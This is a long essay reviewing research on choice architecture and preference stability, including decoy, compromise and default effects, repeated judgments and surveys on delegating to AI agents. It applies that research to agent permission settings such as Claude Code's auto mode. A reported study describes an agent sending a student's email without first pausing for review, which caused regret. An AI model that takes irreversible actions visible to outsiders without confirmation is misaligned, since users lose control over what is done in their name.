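The decoy effect probably has little influence in practice. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it typically disappeared when people could taste a drink, or when a photograph replaced even one of the numbers. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts had produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when people already have strong preferences or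 cannot easily see that the decoy is inferior. That defense is reasonable, but it limits the effect to a narrow set of choices. Settings screens usually describe modes in words, so users would often fail to notice that one mode was worse than another in every way.

In the compromise effect, an option gains share by becoming the middle one rather than by being compared with an inferior one. Itamar Simonson predicted and found this effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), and it was stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others. In a later study by Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 model was added, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the $170 one. The compromise effect has held up better than the decoy effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann and colleagues found a general tendency to avoid extremes, though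 its strength depended on the products and features involved.

Claude Code gained a middle option of this kind, auto mode, in March 2026. Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permission prompts altogether, which placed it between that extreme and the cautious default of the time. But the mode with no prompts appears among the modes users can cycle through with a keyboard shortcut only if they have enabled it. For everyone else, auto mode is the most permissive choice in the cycle. If the compromise effect applies here, more people would choose auto mode when the riskier mode is also visible. Comparing existing users who have enabled the riskier mode with those who haven't would not test this, because the first group probably tolerates more risk anyway. A test would have to randomly assign which users see the longer menu.

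Cookie consent notices provide direct evidence of how rearranging a menu affects choices. Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, had 40 people install a browser extension that showed them different notice designs as they used the web. Moving the option to refuse off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People could refuse in every version, but some versions required an extra step, so effort was probably part of the cause. The sample was small, but Christine Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, found a similar pattern among more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More visitors accepted tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when it asked about each category or company. An AI agent that asked for "access to your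 mailbox" in one step would probably get more agreement than one that asked separately about reading, drafting, sending and deleting.

### The option that applies if you do nothing

A default effect occurs when more people end up with an option because it applies unless they change it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

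Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with about nine times as many people answering the donor question. This time, 62.5% agreed to donate when the default was not donating, 73.5% when it was donating, and 69.7% when there was no default. The gap between the two defaults was 11 points, down from 40 in the original. The donor default multiplied the odds of agreeing (the number who agree for each one who refuses) by 5.93 in the original and 1.67 in the replication. Under a standard conversion, *d* ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, these are effects of about 0.98 and 0.28. In both experiments, people without a default answered more like those who started as donors, so most of the gap seems to come from the non-donor default holding back people who would have said yes if simply asked.

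The default had no overall effect on whether the same people agreed to be contacted for future surveys, with 60.5% agreeing when they had to opt out and 61.1% when they had to opt in. Perhaps many of them already knew whether they wanted more surveys, but the confusing negative wording makes the result hard to interpret. Among people who saw the positive wording, consent was higher under opt-out (93.1%) than under opt-in (88.6%), as expected.

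The best-known field evidence comes from retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its savings plan. Participation was 86% among people hired under the new policy and 49% among those hired in the year before it. Many of the new savers also kept the default contribution and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

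A default can have a large effect on what people do in the first year but a much smaller one on what they eventually have. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed savers at nine plans and accounted for people changing jobs, withdrawing their money and opting out later. They found that automatic enrollment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. Several of the studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default backfired. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. The paper also compared three explanations for why defaults work: changing a default takes effort, people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they may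 judge gains and losses relative to it. Defaults had larger effects when they plausibly worked as a recommendation or a reference point. There was no such clear pattern for effort, although effort must matter when a setting is hard to find.

Studies of what people think about while deciding give the reference point some support. *A meta analysis of query theory* combined 27 papers on the theory that early thoughts crowd out later ones. It found that a decision's framing changed the order in which considerations came to mind (*d* = 0.34), and that this order, together with the content of the thoughts, explained part of framing's effect on choice. Someone whose agent already asks before acting might think first of the mistakes they would no longer catch if it stopped asking, while someone whose agent already runs freely might think first of the interruptions if it started.

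If a settings screen has a preselected mode, the three explanations give different meanings to a user's leaving it unchanged. If the user left it alone because changing it was a nuisance, the setting is weak evidence of how they want the agent to behave. If they took the default as expert advice, they made a decision of sorts, but one that depends on the company having sound judgment and their interests in mind. If the default became their reference point, they may now sincerely prefer it, though they would have preferred the other mode had they started there.

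### What the dispute over nudges means for defaults

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves the options in place. In 2022 researchers disputed whether nudges work at all. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so two other teams reanalyzed the data with methods that try to correct for the missing failures. "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", a reply by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, reported an average of 0.04. Barnabás Szászi and colleagues got −0.01.

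Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that neither average is useful. Both corrections assume that the true effects form a bell curve. A bell curve centered near zero contains almost as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work, but 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections therefore imply that researchers left a great many negative effects unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

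*Replication Index* also averages only the positive side of each fitted curve, and gets 0.44 from one model and 0.26 from the other. These averages would be positive even if the effects varied around zero, and a designer cannot know in advance whether a new screen's effect will be positive. The estimates of the true effects' standard deviation, 0.5 and 0.3, are more useful because they show that some individual nudges could work well even if the true average were zero.

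A near-zero average across all nudges is weak evidence about defaults, because it includes interventions as different from a preselected box as a cafeteria serving larger portions. Defaults have better evidence, including a large preregistered replication and large increases in enrollment at several employers. But unpublished failures may also have inflated the effect size of 0.68 from Jachimowicz and colleagues, which comes mostly from published work, and the organ-donation replication found an effect less than half as large. A company that preselects a mode for an agent should expect to shift some users toward it, but it would have to measure how many.

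### Defaults on consent notices and phones

The closest measurements come from research on privacy. In the German experiments, Utz and colleagues compared cookie notices with boxes already ticked to notices where visitors had to tick them themselves. Preselection had a large effect. With nothing preselected, about one visitor in a thousand agreed to every category or company. The figure is low partly because many people ignore cookie notices, and ignoring a notice doesn't express a wish for privacy either.

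In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Dominique Machuletz and Rainer Böhme (2020) showed cookie dialogs to 150 university students, some of whom saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once. Those students agreed to more purposes than the others, were worse at remembering what they had agreed to, and more often regretted their choices when shown them again. This suggests that at least some of them had agreed to something they did not want, rather than accepting the default as good advice.

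Permission settings on phones can also stay in place for a long time without anyone endorsing them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi et al., 2015), 23 Android users received a tool for managing permissions and messages about how often their apps had used their data. Of these users, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. The study was small, and telling users how often their data has been used is itself a way of framing the choice, but many of them had kept permissions that they tightened once they were prompted to review them.

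All of these studies concern access to data. Users might change a bad default for an agent sooner than one for cookies, because most people see no consequence from a cookie but would quickly see one if an agent sent the wrong email. If the default made the agent ask for approval too often, the daily prompts would also give them a reason to change it. The consent experiments don't test either effect.

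### Claude Code's change of default

In August 2026 a default of exactly this kind changed for users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode, where an automated classifier reviews most actions in place of the user. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on August 14. What happened to a user depended on what their settings contained at the time:

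| Situation before the change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| No default mode saved | New sessions start in auto mode, and the user sees a notice |
| A different default saved by the user | The saved mode stays, but the user may get a single question about switching |
| A default set by a Team administrator | No change |
| Enterprise plans, the API and cloud platforms | Auto mode remains optional for the time being |

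Anthropic later extended the change to interactive sessions on every plan and provider. On October 22 it also said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, so people who don't write software would face the same question.

The policy treats a saved setting as a choice and a missing one as no choice. The first assumption is sensible, because saving a mode is better evidence of a preference than doing nothing, and Anthropic left saved modes in place unless the user agreed to change them. The second is weaker, because until August, people who liked approving every action already had Manual mode and had no reason to save it. Their settings looked the same as those of people who had never thought about the matter, so the policy moved both groups to auto mode.

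People who had saved another mode were asked about auto mode, but people who had been using Manual without saving it were notified of the change but not asked whether they wanted to keep Manual. They can switch modes for the current session with a single keystroke, but to keep Manual for every session, terminal users have to save it in a settings file. Some people who would rather approve each action will probably switch modes for a few sessions and then stop bothering.

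Existing permission rules still apply in auto mode, except allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits every Python command. Anthropic sets these rules aside without deleting them, and they take effect again if the user leaves auto mode. So although the new default removed a check by the user, it added a classifier check for people who had told Claude Code to run any Python command without asking.

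Each explanation of default effects could apply here. Saving Manual as the setting takes effort, and Anthropic strongly recommended auto mode, citing how readily users approve prompts and tests in which auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on safety. If those tests are sound, following the recommendation is reasonable, and the default may be a good one even for people who never formed a view. Users also have different reference points. A programmer who worked in Manual for a year may feel they have lost a safeguard, while someone who installed Claude Code in September has only known auto mode and would find that Manual adds interruptions.

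For this reason, the number of people in auto mode after August doesn't measure how many prefer it, and the number in Manual before August has the same problem. Following the same people across both defaults would reveal more, because anyone who ends up in the same mode under both has switched away from at least one default. Researchers could also compare plans that switched in August with those that switched later, but enterprise users work under administrators and on different kinds of code, so a difference between the groups could have many causes. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to start in auto mode, in Manual, or on a screen with nothing preselected, then check which mode they use a few months later.

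## The kinds of stability and the evidence for each

A preference about agent autonomy can be stable in four senses, and an agent that relies on a setting may need only some of them. A user whose agent is still in the same mode months after setup has a stable preference in one sense, but might pick another mode if the screen were worded differently, or want a different mode for other tasks.

A preference is stable over time if the person gives the same answer to the same question a month later. It is stable across ways of asking if equivalent questions, such as whether to "allow" or "forbid" an action, lead to the same result. It is stable across situations if the person wants the same thing for client email, colleague email and payments. It is stable within one kind of situation if the person wants the same thing for Tuesday's client email as for Monday's, when nothing relevant differs between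 them.

### Four tests for one email user

If the user who chose "ask before sending email" picks the same option every month, the preference is stable over time. Suppose a monthly survey also asks whether the agent should be allowed to email people outside the company, and whether it should be forbidden to, and the user says no to both every month. The answers stay the same from month to month but contradict each other, so the preference is unstable across ways of asking. The student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed was unstable in the same way.

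The user might instead read every message to a client closely and wave through messages to colleagues. That preference varies across situations but is stable within each. It is not inconsistent, because a mistake with a client costs more, and one sentence describes the whole policy: "ask me before you email a client." An agent that averaged over all the user's email would get both kinds wrong. (A later section looks at how consistent people's data-sharing permissions are within a context.)

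A user's preferences can also look stable across situations but be unpredictable from one email to the next. A user might reject one draft in five for clients and colleagues alike, with nothing to distinguish the rejected drafts from the approved ones. A summary by situation would look stable, but it wouldn't help the agent predict what the user will say about the next email. A user who is consistent in every other way might also change their mind over time, wanting approvals in March but not in June, after months of good drafts.

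Treating variation by situation as reasonable is risky because, with enough categories, some rule will fit any set of answers. For example, a user's rejections might happen to match "emails over 100 words sent before lunch". Such a rule deserves trust only if it also predicts the user's decisions about new emails. Ideally, the user would also agree with the rule after reading it.

An agent that acts in June on a setting the user chose in March relies on stability over time. If it treats approval of one client email as approval of the next, it relies on stability within one kind of situation. If it loosens its checks on payments because the user approves emails, it relies on stability across situations. A company that infers preferences from its settings page relies on stability across ways of asking, since another company would have worded the page differently.

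### What 80% agreement can hide

Retest agreement is the share of people who give the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose a company asks its users whether their agent should check with them before sending email, then asks again some weeks later, and 80% give the same answer both times. Two very different populations could produce that 80%.

In a misreporting population, everyone has a fixed preference but reports the wrong answer with some probability *e*, perhaps from haste. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

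(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.80, which gives *e* ≈ 0.11.

In a guessing population, 60% of people have a fixed answer and always give it, while the other 40% have no preference and answer at random. The guessers match their own earlier answer half the time, so agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Asking a third time doesn't help. The share of people who give the same answer all three times is (1 − *e*)³ + *e*³ = 0.70 in the misreporting population and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 in the guessing one. The agreement figures first differ with four rounds:

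| One person's four answers | Misreporting population | Guessing population |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 62% | 65% |
| Three against one | 32% | 20% |
| Two against two | 6% | 15% |

Someone with a fixed preference produces an even split only by slipping exactly twice, which happens with probability 6*e*²(1 − *e*)² = 0.06. A guesser produces one in 6 of the 16 possible sequences, so if 40% of users guess, their even splits make up 0.40 × 6/16 = 0.15 of all responses. Among 1,000 users, the company would see about 60 even splits in the first case and 150 in the second.

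Averaging repeated answers corrects for misreporting but not for guessing. In the misreporting population, a single answer is wrong 11% of the time, the majority of three answers 3.5% of the time, and the majority of five about 1.2% of the time. For the guessers, the majority of five answers is as random as a single answer, and five more answers would reverse it half the time. More rounds can show which users are guessing but can't give them a preference. The company would do better to give these users a cautious default or a more concrete question than to treat their majority answer as an instruction.

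Real users are probably a mixture. The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent of the last, so people who remember and repeat their earlier answer will look more stable than they are. Someone who changes their mind after the second round will also give an even split, but in the order yes, yes, no, no. With only four answers, this order is weak evidence of a real change, because a guesser switches exactly once in 6 of the 16 possible sequences. With ten answers, a guesser would do this only about 2% of the time (18 of 1,024 sequences), so a single lasting switch would be good evidence.

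### Were the preferences there from the start?

Even when a person's answer stays fixed, where it came from is still an open question. In 2008 Itamar Simonson, who had discovered the compromise effect, argued that researchers had taken the idea that preferences are constructed too far. According to *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008), he objected that experimenters often used methods that made effects as likely as possible, at the expense of realism. He also thought that people have "inherent" preferences, stable dispositions that exist before anyone tests them and can lie dormant. For example, someone might have been disposed to like a motion-sensitive game controller years before one existed, and found out only when they tried one.

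Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, replied that a constructed preference can still be stable, as with the bookkeeper's weekly log. They also found Simonson's notion of "inherent" unclear, and argued that construction can affect people's experience of a thing as well as their predictions about it. If so, a person's enjoyment of the controller doesn't show that the preference already existed.

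Kivetz and colleagues take a position in between. They think people have lasting dispositions toward broad qualities such as comfort or speed, which the situation then turns into preferences for particular products. They point out that menu effects presuppose some stable preferences, since a decoy can only work on people who already prefer lower prices and higher quality. A model that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993 puts the two parts together:

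*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θg*(*x*, *S*).

Here *V* is how attractive option *x* is on menu *S*, *v* is its value regardless of the menu, *g* is what the menu adds, and *θ* is the weight on *g*. For an email user, *v* might reflect a dread of embarrassing messages to clients, and *g* the added appeal of whichever option is in the middle. As with the bets, how the question is asked matters most when the options are close in *v*.

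The equation also helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. Choices from one menu reveal only the total, so if every user sees the same settings screen, no amount of data from it can separate the two parts. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference drove a particular choice. Much of the disagreement is about what to call a stable answer that people work out on the spot, and an agent can follow that answer whatever it is called. How far the answer moves when the screen changes matters more, and a company can measure that by varying the screen.

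Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to eliminate preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. According to this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first. Their early choices are erratic, and practice, feedback and real incentives bring later choices closer to what they want. This fits the market experiments in which reversals disappeared after repetition and penalties. If the hypothesis also holds for preferences about agents, the settings an experienced user chooses are much better evidence of what they want than the ones they picked on the first day.

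But people's answers could also settle because they remember one they once constructed and keep giving it. Both explanations predict that answers become more consistent with experience, but they differ on where people end up. An experiment could distinguish them by randomly assigning new Claude Code users a starting mode and, after a few months, requiring everyone to choose again from a screen with nothing preselected. The groups should converge if users discover their preferences, and stay apart if users hold on to whatever they started with.

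### How preferences settle

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested which parts of experience make preferences stable. They needed something unfamiliar, so they used annoying noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points listeners earned toward their pay. Eighty-four students started in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of noises, and some also heard them. Others made 20 easy choices, where one option was the same noise for fewer points, or 20 hard choices, where each noise was better in some respect. Everyone then chose between all 45 pairs from a new set of ten noises and rated the ten.

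The students who had practiced on easy choices were more confident in their later choices than those who had practiced on hard ones, but they were not more consistent. If anything, the hard-choice group's choices contradicted their final ratings less often, although none of the planned comparisons of total contradictions was statistically significant. A setup screen with obvious questions ("May the agent delete all your files without asking?") might similarly make users more confident without preparing them for a close call, such as whether the agent may reply to a client at night.

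In another experiment, 182 students read about two products, and half of them also had to choose between them. Those who chose gave narrower ranges when asked how much each feature mattered. The evidence for this difference was marginal, since the reported *p*-value of 0.055 matches a one-sided test and the usual two-sided value is about 0.11. In the last experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so these preferences were still far from settled despite the improvement.

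Hoeffler and Ariely measured consistency by comparing students' choices with ratings the students gave at the end. Later choices were closer in time to those ratings, so contradictions would have become rarer even if the students' preferences had only been drifting. The experiments fit the idea that choosing helps people settle their preferences, but they don't rule out drift.

A preference can also strengthen during a decision and then fade. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, then choose between a job with better pay and vacation and one with a shorter commute and a private office. When the students rated the features again just after choosing, they liked the chosen job's advantages more and minded its drawbacks less. A week later, their ratings no longer differed significantly from the original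 ones.

In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. It lasted longer among students who had picked the better-paid job in the first pair, and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. Some ratings in the first experiment also did not return to normal. Before choosing, students rated the importance of the features on which their chosen job was worse at 5.7 out of 8. This rating fell to 4.6 at the decision and was still only 4.8 a week later. The first experiment also had only 28 people, so not detecting a remaining shift is weak evidence that it had gone.

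The students mostly chose what they had preferred beforehand, so deciding exaggerated their preferences without reversing them. If the same happens during setup, a user's choice of "ask before sending email" may be a fair guide to which way they lean, but their reasons will sound stronger then than they will 15 minutes later. Simon and colleagues expected shifts to last longer when the features are new to people or when people keep revisiting the decision. Both conditions could apply to someone whose first agent prompts them every day.

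*Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) cites other researchers' reports of constructed preferences that lasted for years. Its own experiment shows how one menu can affect choices from the next. Some students first chose everyday products from pairs, others chose from the same pairs plus a decoy, and a third group made no choices. About five minutes later, everyone chose from new menus with a middle option. The decoy group picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for the group that saw plain pairs and 49% for the group that had made no earlier choices.

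Shen and Liu think the decoys helped students learn which features mattered to them. They may be right, but the decoys were also designed to push choices toward particular products. If someone resists the second menu because the first one pushed them toward a product, their preferences are more stable but no closer to what they would otherwise have wanted.

### Stable descriptions and unstable choices

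The largest body of evidence on stability over time concerns risk. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests. The 39 measures included games and gambles (mostly for real money), questionnaires about willingness to take risks, and reports of risky habits such as smoking. Six months later, 109 of the participants came back.

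The questionnaires were a better guide than the games, even though the games had money at stake. Answers to different questionnaires correlated at 0.20 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Results from different games correlated at only 0.08, and when Frey and colleagues ranked people by their average performance across the games, the spread was close to what random rankings would give. The questionnaires were also more closely related to reported habits (0.13) than the games were (0.03). The average correlation between questionnaires and games was 0.06.

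Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from what the measures had in common, a single score for how much risk a person tends to take. It came mainly from the questionnaires and was highly reliable over the six months. According to a University of Basel summary, the factor accounted for 61% of the variation that the statistical model explained. People's willingness to take risks is therefore fairly stable over time when they describe it in general terms, but it varies considerably with the way it is measured.

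Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, extended the comparison to 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. People's reports of their attitudes and habits were again more stable over time than their behavior in tasks, though stability varied with age and the kind of risk. Agreement between measures was low.

These results are evidence against assuming that what users do is always a better guide than what they say. But the behavior came from short games, and a user's approvals over several months contain far more information than one gamble. The habits, like the questionnaire answers, were self-reported, which could have inflated the match between them. A stable general description also may not show what a user wants in a specific case. A user could call themselves cautious every year for ten years and still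 have no firm view on whether an agent should ask before moving a meeting.

These studies also mostly measure reliability by whether people keep the same rank relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the measure would look perfectly reliable. But an agent needs to know whether a particular user wants a prompt, and it can't tell that just from knowing that the user is more cautious than most people. Averages can also hide changes. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), a study of 2,266 people questioned daily during 2020, found that their attitudes to risk changed from day to day with news of COVID-19 hospitalizations, while comparisons of averages between survey waves suggested little change.

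### Real change and noise in repeated judgments

The best evidence from repeatedly asking the same people the same questions comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life they would gain. Each of the five sessions had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

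Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapping sides so that people would not recognize them. Someone who completed all five sessions judged each of these pairs ten times. On average, people departed from their most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Guessing would produce departures of about 34% over six answers and 38% over ten. People changed their answers least on the two pairs where seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

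Keswani and colleagues also used each person's other answers to estimate how close a call each repeated pair was for them. People were less consistent on closer calls, which the researchers took as a sign that the changes were not just random noise. But noise would produce the same pattern, because a small lapse of attention can change someone's answer on a close call but rarely on an easy one. The result shows that a single misreporting rate, like the 11% in the earlier calculation, is too simple, because the rate depends on the question.

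To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. They corrected for chance by computing

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so two models that agreed on 85% of new pairs, when chance would give 50%, would score 0.7. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so the models would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed. That cannot easily explain why agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which is better evidence of real drift. The trend was weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12.

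The researchers split people at the median on both measures. The largest group, 153 people, was relatively unstable in both their repeated answers and their models, and the weights they gave to features kept shifting. Another 147 people were relatively stable on both and relied more and more over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. Forty-nine people had stable answers but changing models, and 55 had changing answers but stable models. AI models trained on a single person's answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse over time.

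This only partly separates change from noise. The people who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. Their choices would look the same either way. The study also covered at most about two weeks of hypothetical decisions, and the people who stayed for at least three sessions were probably more careful than those who dropped out.

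Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can rarely tell from choices alone why an individual changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons. A short question from the agent might likewise help explain the forty approved emails, but the answer would need checking. In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers tended to overstate how many features they had used, and Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made.

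## What people say they want from agents and what they do

Research on preferences about agents is newer and more limited than research on preferences about risk or kidney allocation. It consists mostly of one-time surveys and usage figures that companies published about their own products. In the surveys, people usually want an agent to do much of a task while they keep some control over it. In the usage figures, programmers approve nearly every request for permission an agent makes, and many turn these requests off. The surveys and usage figures mostly describe different people doing different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

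### How much of a task people would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI system could do a whole task and say how much of the task they would want it to do. Of the 2,601 answers, 16.0% were "none", 17.7% "a little", 25.6% "a moderate amount", 25.8% "a lot" and 15.0% "the entire amount".

How much people wanted to hand over varied with the kind of task. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where almost a third of the answers were "none". People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were to hand over the entire task and 18.7% were to hand over none of it, so any single default for paying bills would go against what many people say they want.

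People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about half a point more automation, after controlling for the task and the person's background. If preferences for automation depend on trust, they would presumably change as trust changes.

Wheeler and colleagues use the term bounded autonomy for the common wish to combine AI execution with human involvement. When people who wanted some automation described how the AI should do the task, they wanted it to carry the task out in 48.0% of their answers and to help or work alongside them in 66.2%. About a quarter of the answers included both. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. People explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers, so the survey is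 stronger evidence that they want to collaborate with the AI than that they want to confirm its actions. The question didn't mention approval, though, and some people may have taken it for granted.

Workers give similar answers about their own jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. But equal partnership was the middle of five levels, and the compromise effect suggests that some people with no firm view would choose the middle of any scale. Adding a level at one end would show how many workers still chose equal partnership when it was no longer the middle level.

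Developers say they supervise agents closely. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and reported that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The chart shows 36% answering "never" and 24% answering "rarely", which adds up to 60%, and Stack Overflow doesn't explain the difference.

The question was whether people currently let agents complete tasks without their intervention, so it measured practice rather than preference. A developer whose employer insists on review would have to answer "never" even if they would rather let the agent run. The options also combined several behaviors. "Never" was explained as reviewing all output before an agent changes or even opens a file. No option described someone who lets an agent read freely but checks every edit, which is a common arrangement.

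### Being asked and feeling in control

If people want control, an agent that asks about everything should reassure them most. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 Americans recruited online. Each person first gave the researchers real personal information, then used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. The information included details they did not want the others in the chat to know.

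The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three levels of autonomy. One agent needed approval for every message. Another sent messages by itself unless a separate model detected something potentially sensitive, in which case it asked first. The third sent every message by itself, and the person could watch but not step in. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all of the person's information, only what the person was willing to share, or none of it.

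When the agent could use everything, people whose agent asked only about risky messages reported less concern about privacy, more trust and a greater sense of control than people who approved every message. Across the experiment, users of this agent were also better at spotting private information in its messages than other participants, including those who had to approve them all. Constant asking may have done so little for people's sense of control because a prompt for every message doesn't show which ones matter.

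Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in concern, trust or willingness to use the agent between people who approved everything and people who could approve nothing. The experiment had about 50 people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a modest difference. Each person also used only one kind of agent, for a few minutes, so the results show how people reacted to that agent, not which one they would have chosen. People can also feel more in control than they are, because an agent that asks for approval only when a risk is detected will send whatever the detector misses.

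### Students who watched an agent send their email

The strongest demand for confirmation comes from people whose agent has just acted without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's machine. After each task, the students gave several ratings from 1 to 5, including how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

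| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students raised the concern that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them. One of them had told the agent to send the email once it was written, so the agent stayed within the literal request, but the student still thought it should have paused for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without their authorization.

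Stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because handing in the wrong assignment could also hurt a student's grade. But in that task OpenClaw only identified the right files, and the student could still check them, whereas the email had already gone to another person. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders matter most, though they acknowledge that they can't separate the two with their five tasks. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order.

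The email had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the regret may have been about its quality. The students were also rating an agent that gave no preview. A student who had approved twenty good drafts that week might have wanted fewer previews.

This reaction would have been hard to predict from answers to a general question. The 20 students were among 64 who had said how much control they like to keep when they delegate to automated systems. Of the 64, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control, 6% preferred full delegation and 5% preferred full manual control. A company that used those answers to configure its agents would have expected divided opinion about the email, but opinion was nearly unanimous.

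### Explanations that people want and don't always read

People rarely bring up transparency unless a researcher does. Requests for sources, reasoning or proof that the AI had done something appeared in only 3.3% of the free-text answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to show proof after cancelling a subscription. When researchers ask about transparency directly, far more people say they want it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners wanted more transparency about the agent's activity and 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. Student users of OpenClaw, asked whether they wanted more visibility into its reasoning and plans, rated their agreement at 4.00 out of 5 on average.

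The same contrast appears for confirmation. In free text, 8.8% of answers reserved some form of control, while the students' average rating for wanting to approve important actions was 4.60 out of 5. The groups differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to the format of the question. Still, a list of options, whether in a survey or on a settings screen, reminds people of things they would not have thought of.

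Of the 107 practitioners who answered, 45 (42.1%) said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey figures don't establish that people ignore information they request. Sixty-two respondents want logs, and because 45 and 62 add up to exactly 107, it's possible that no one both wants logs and skips the reasoning.

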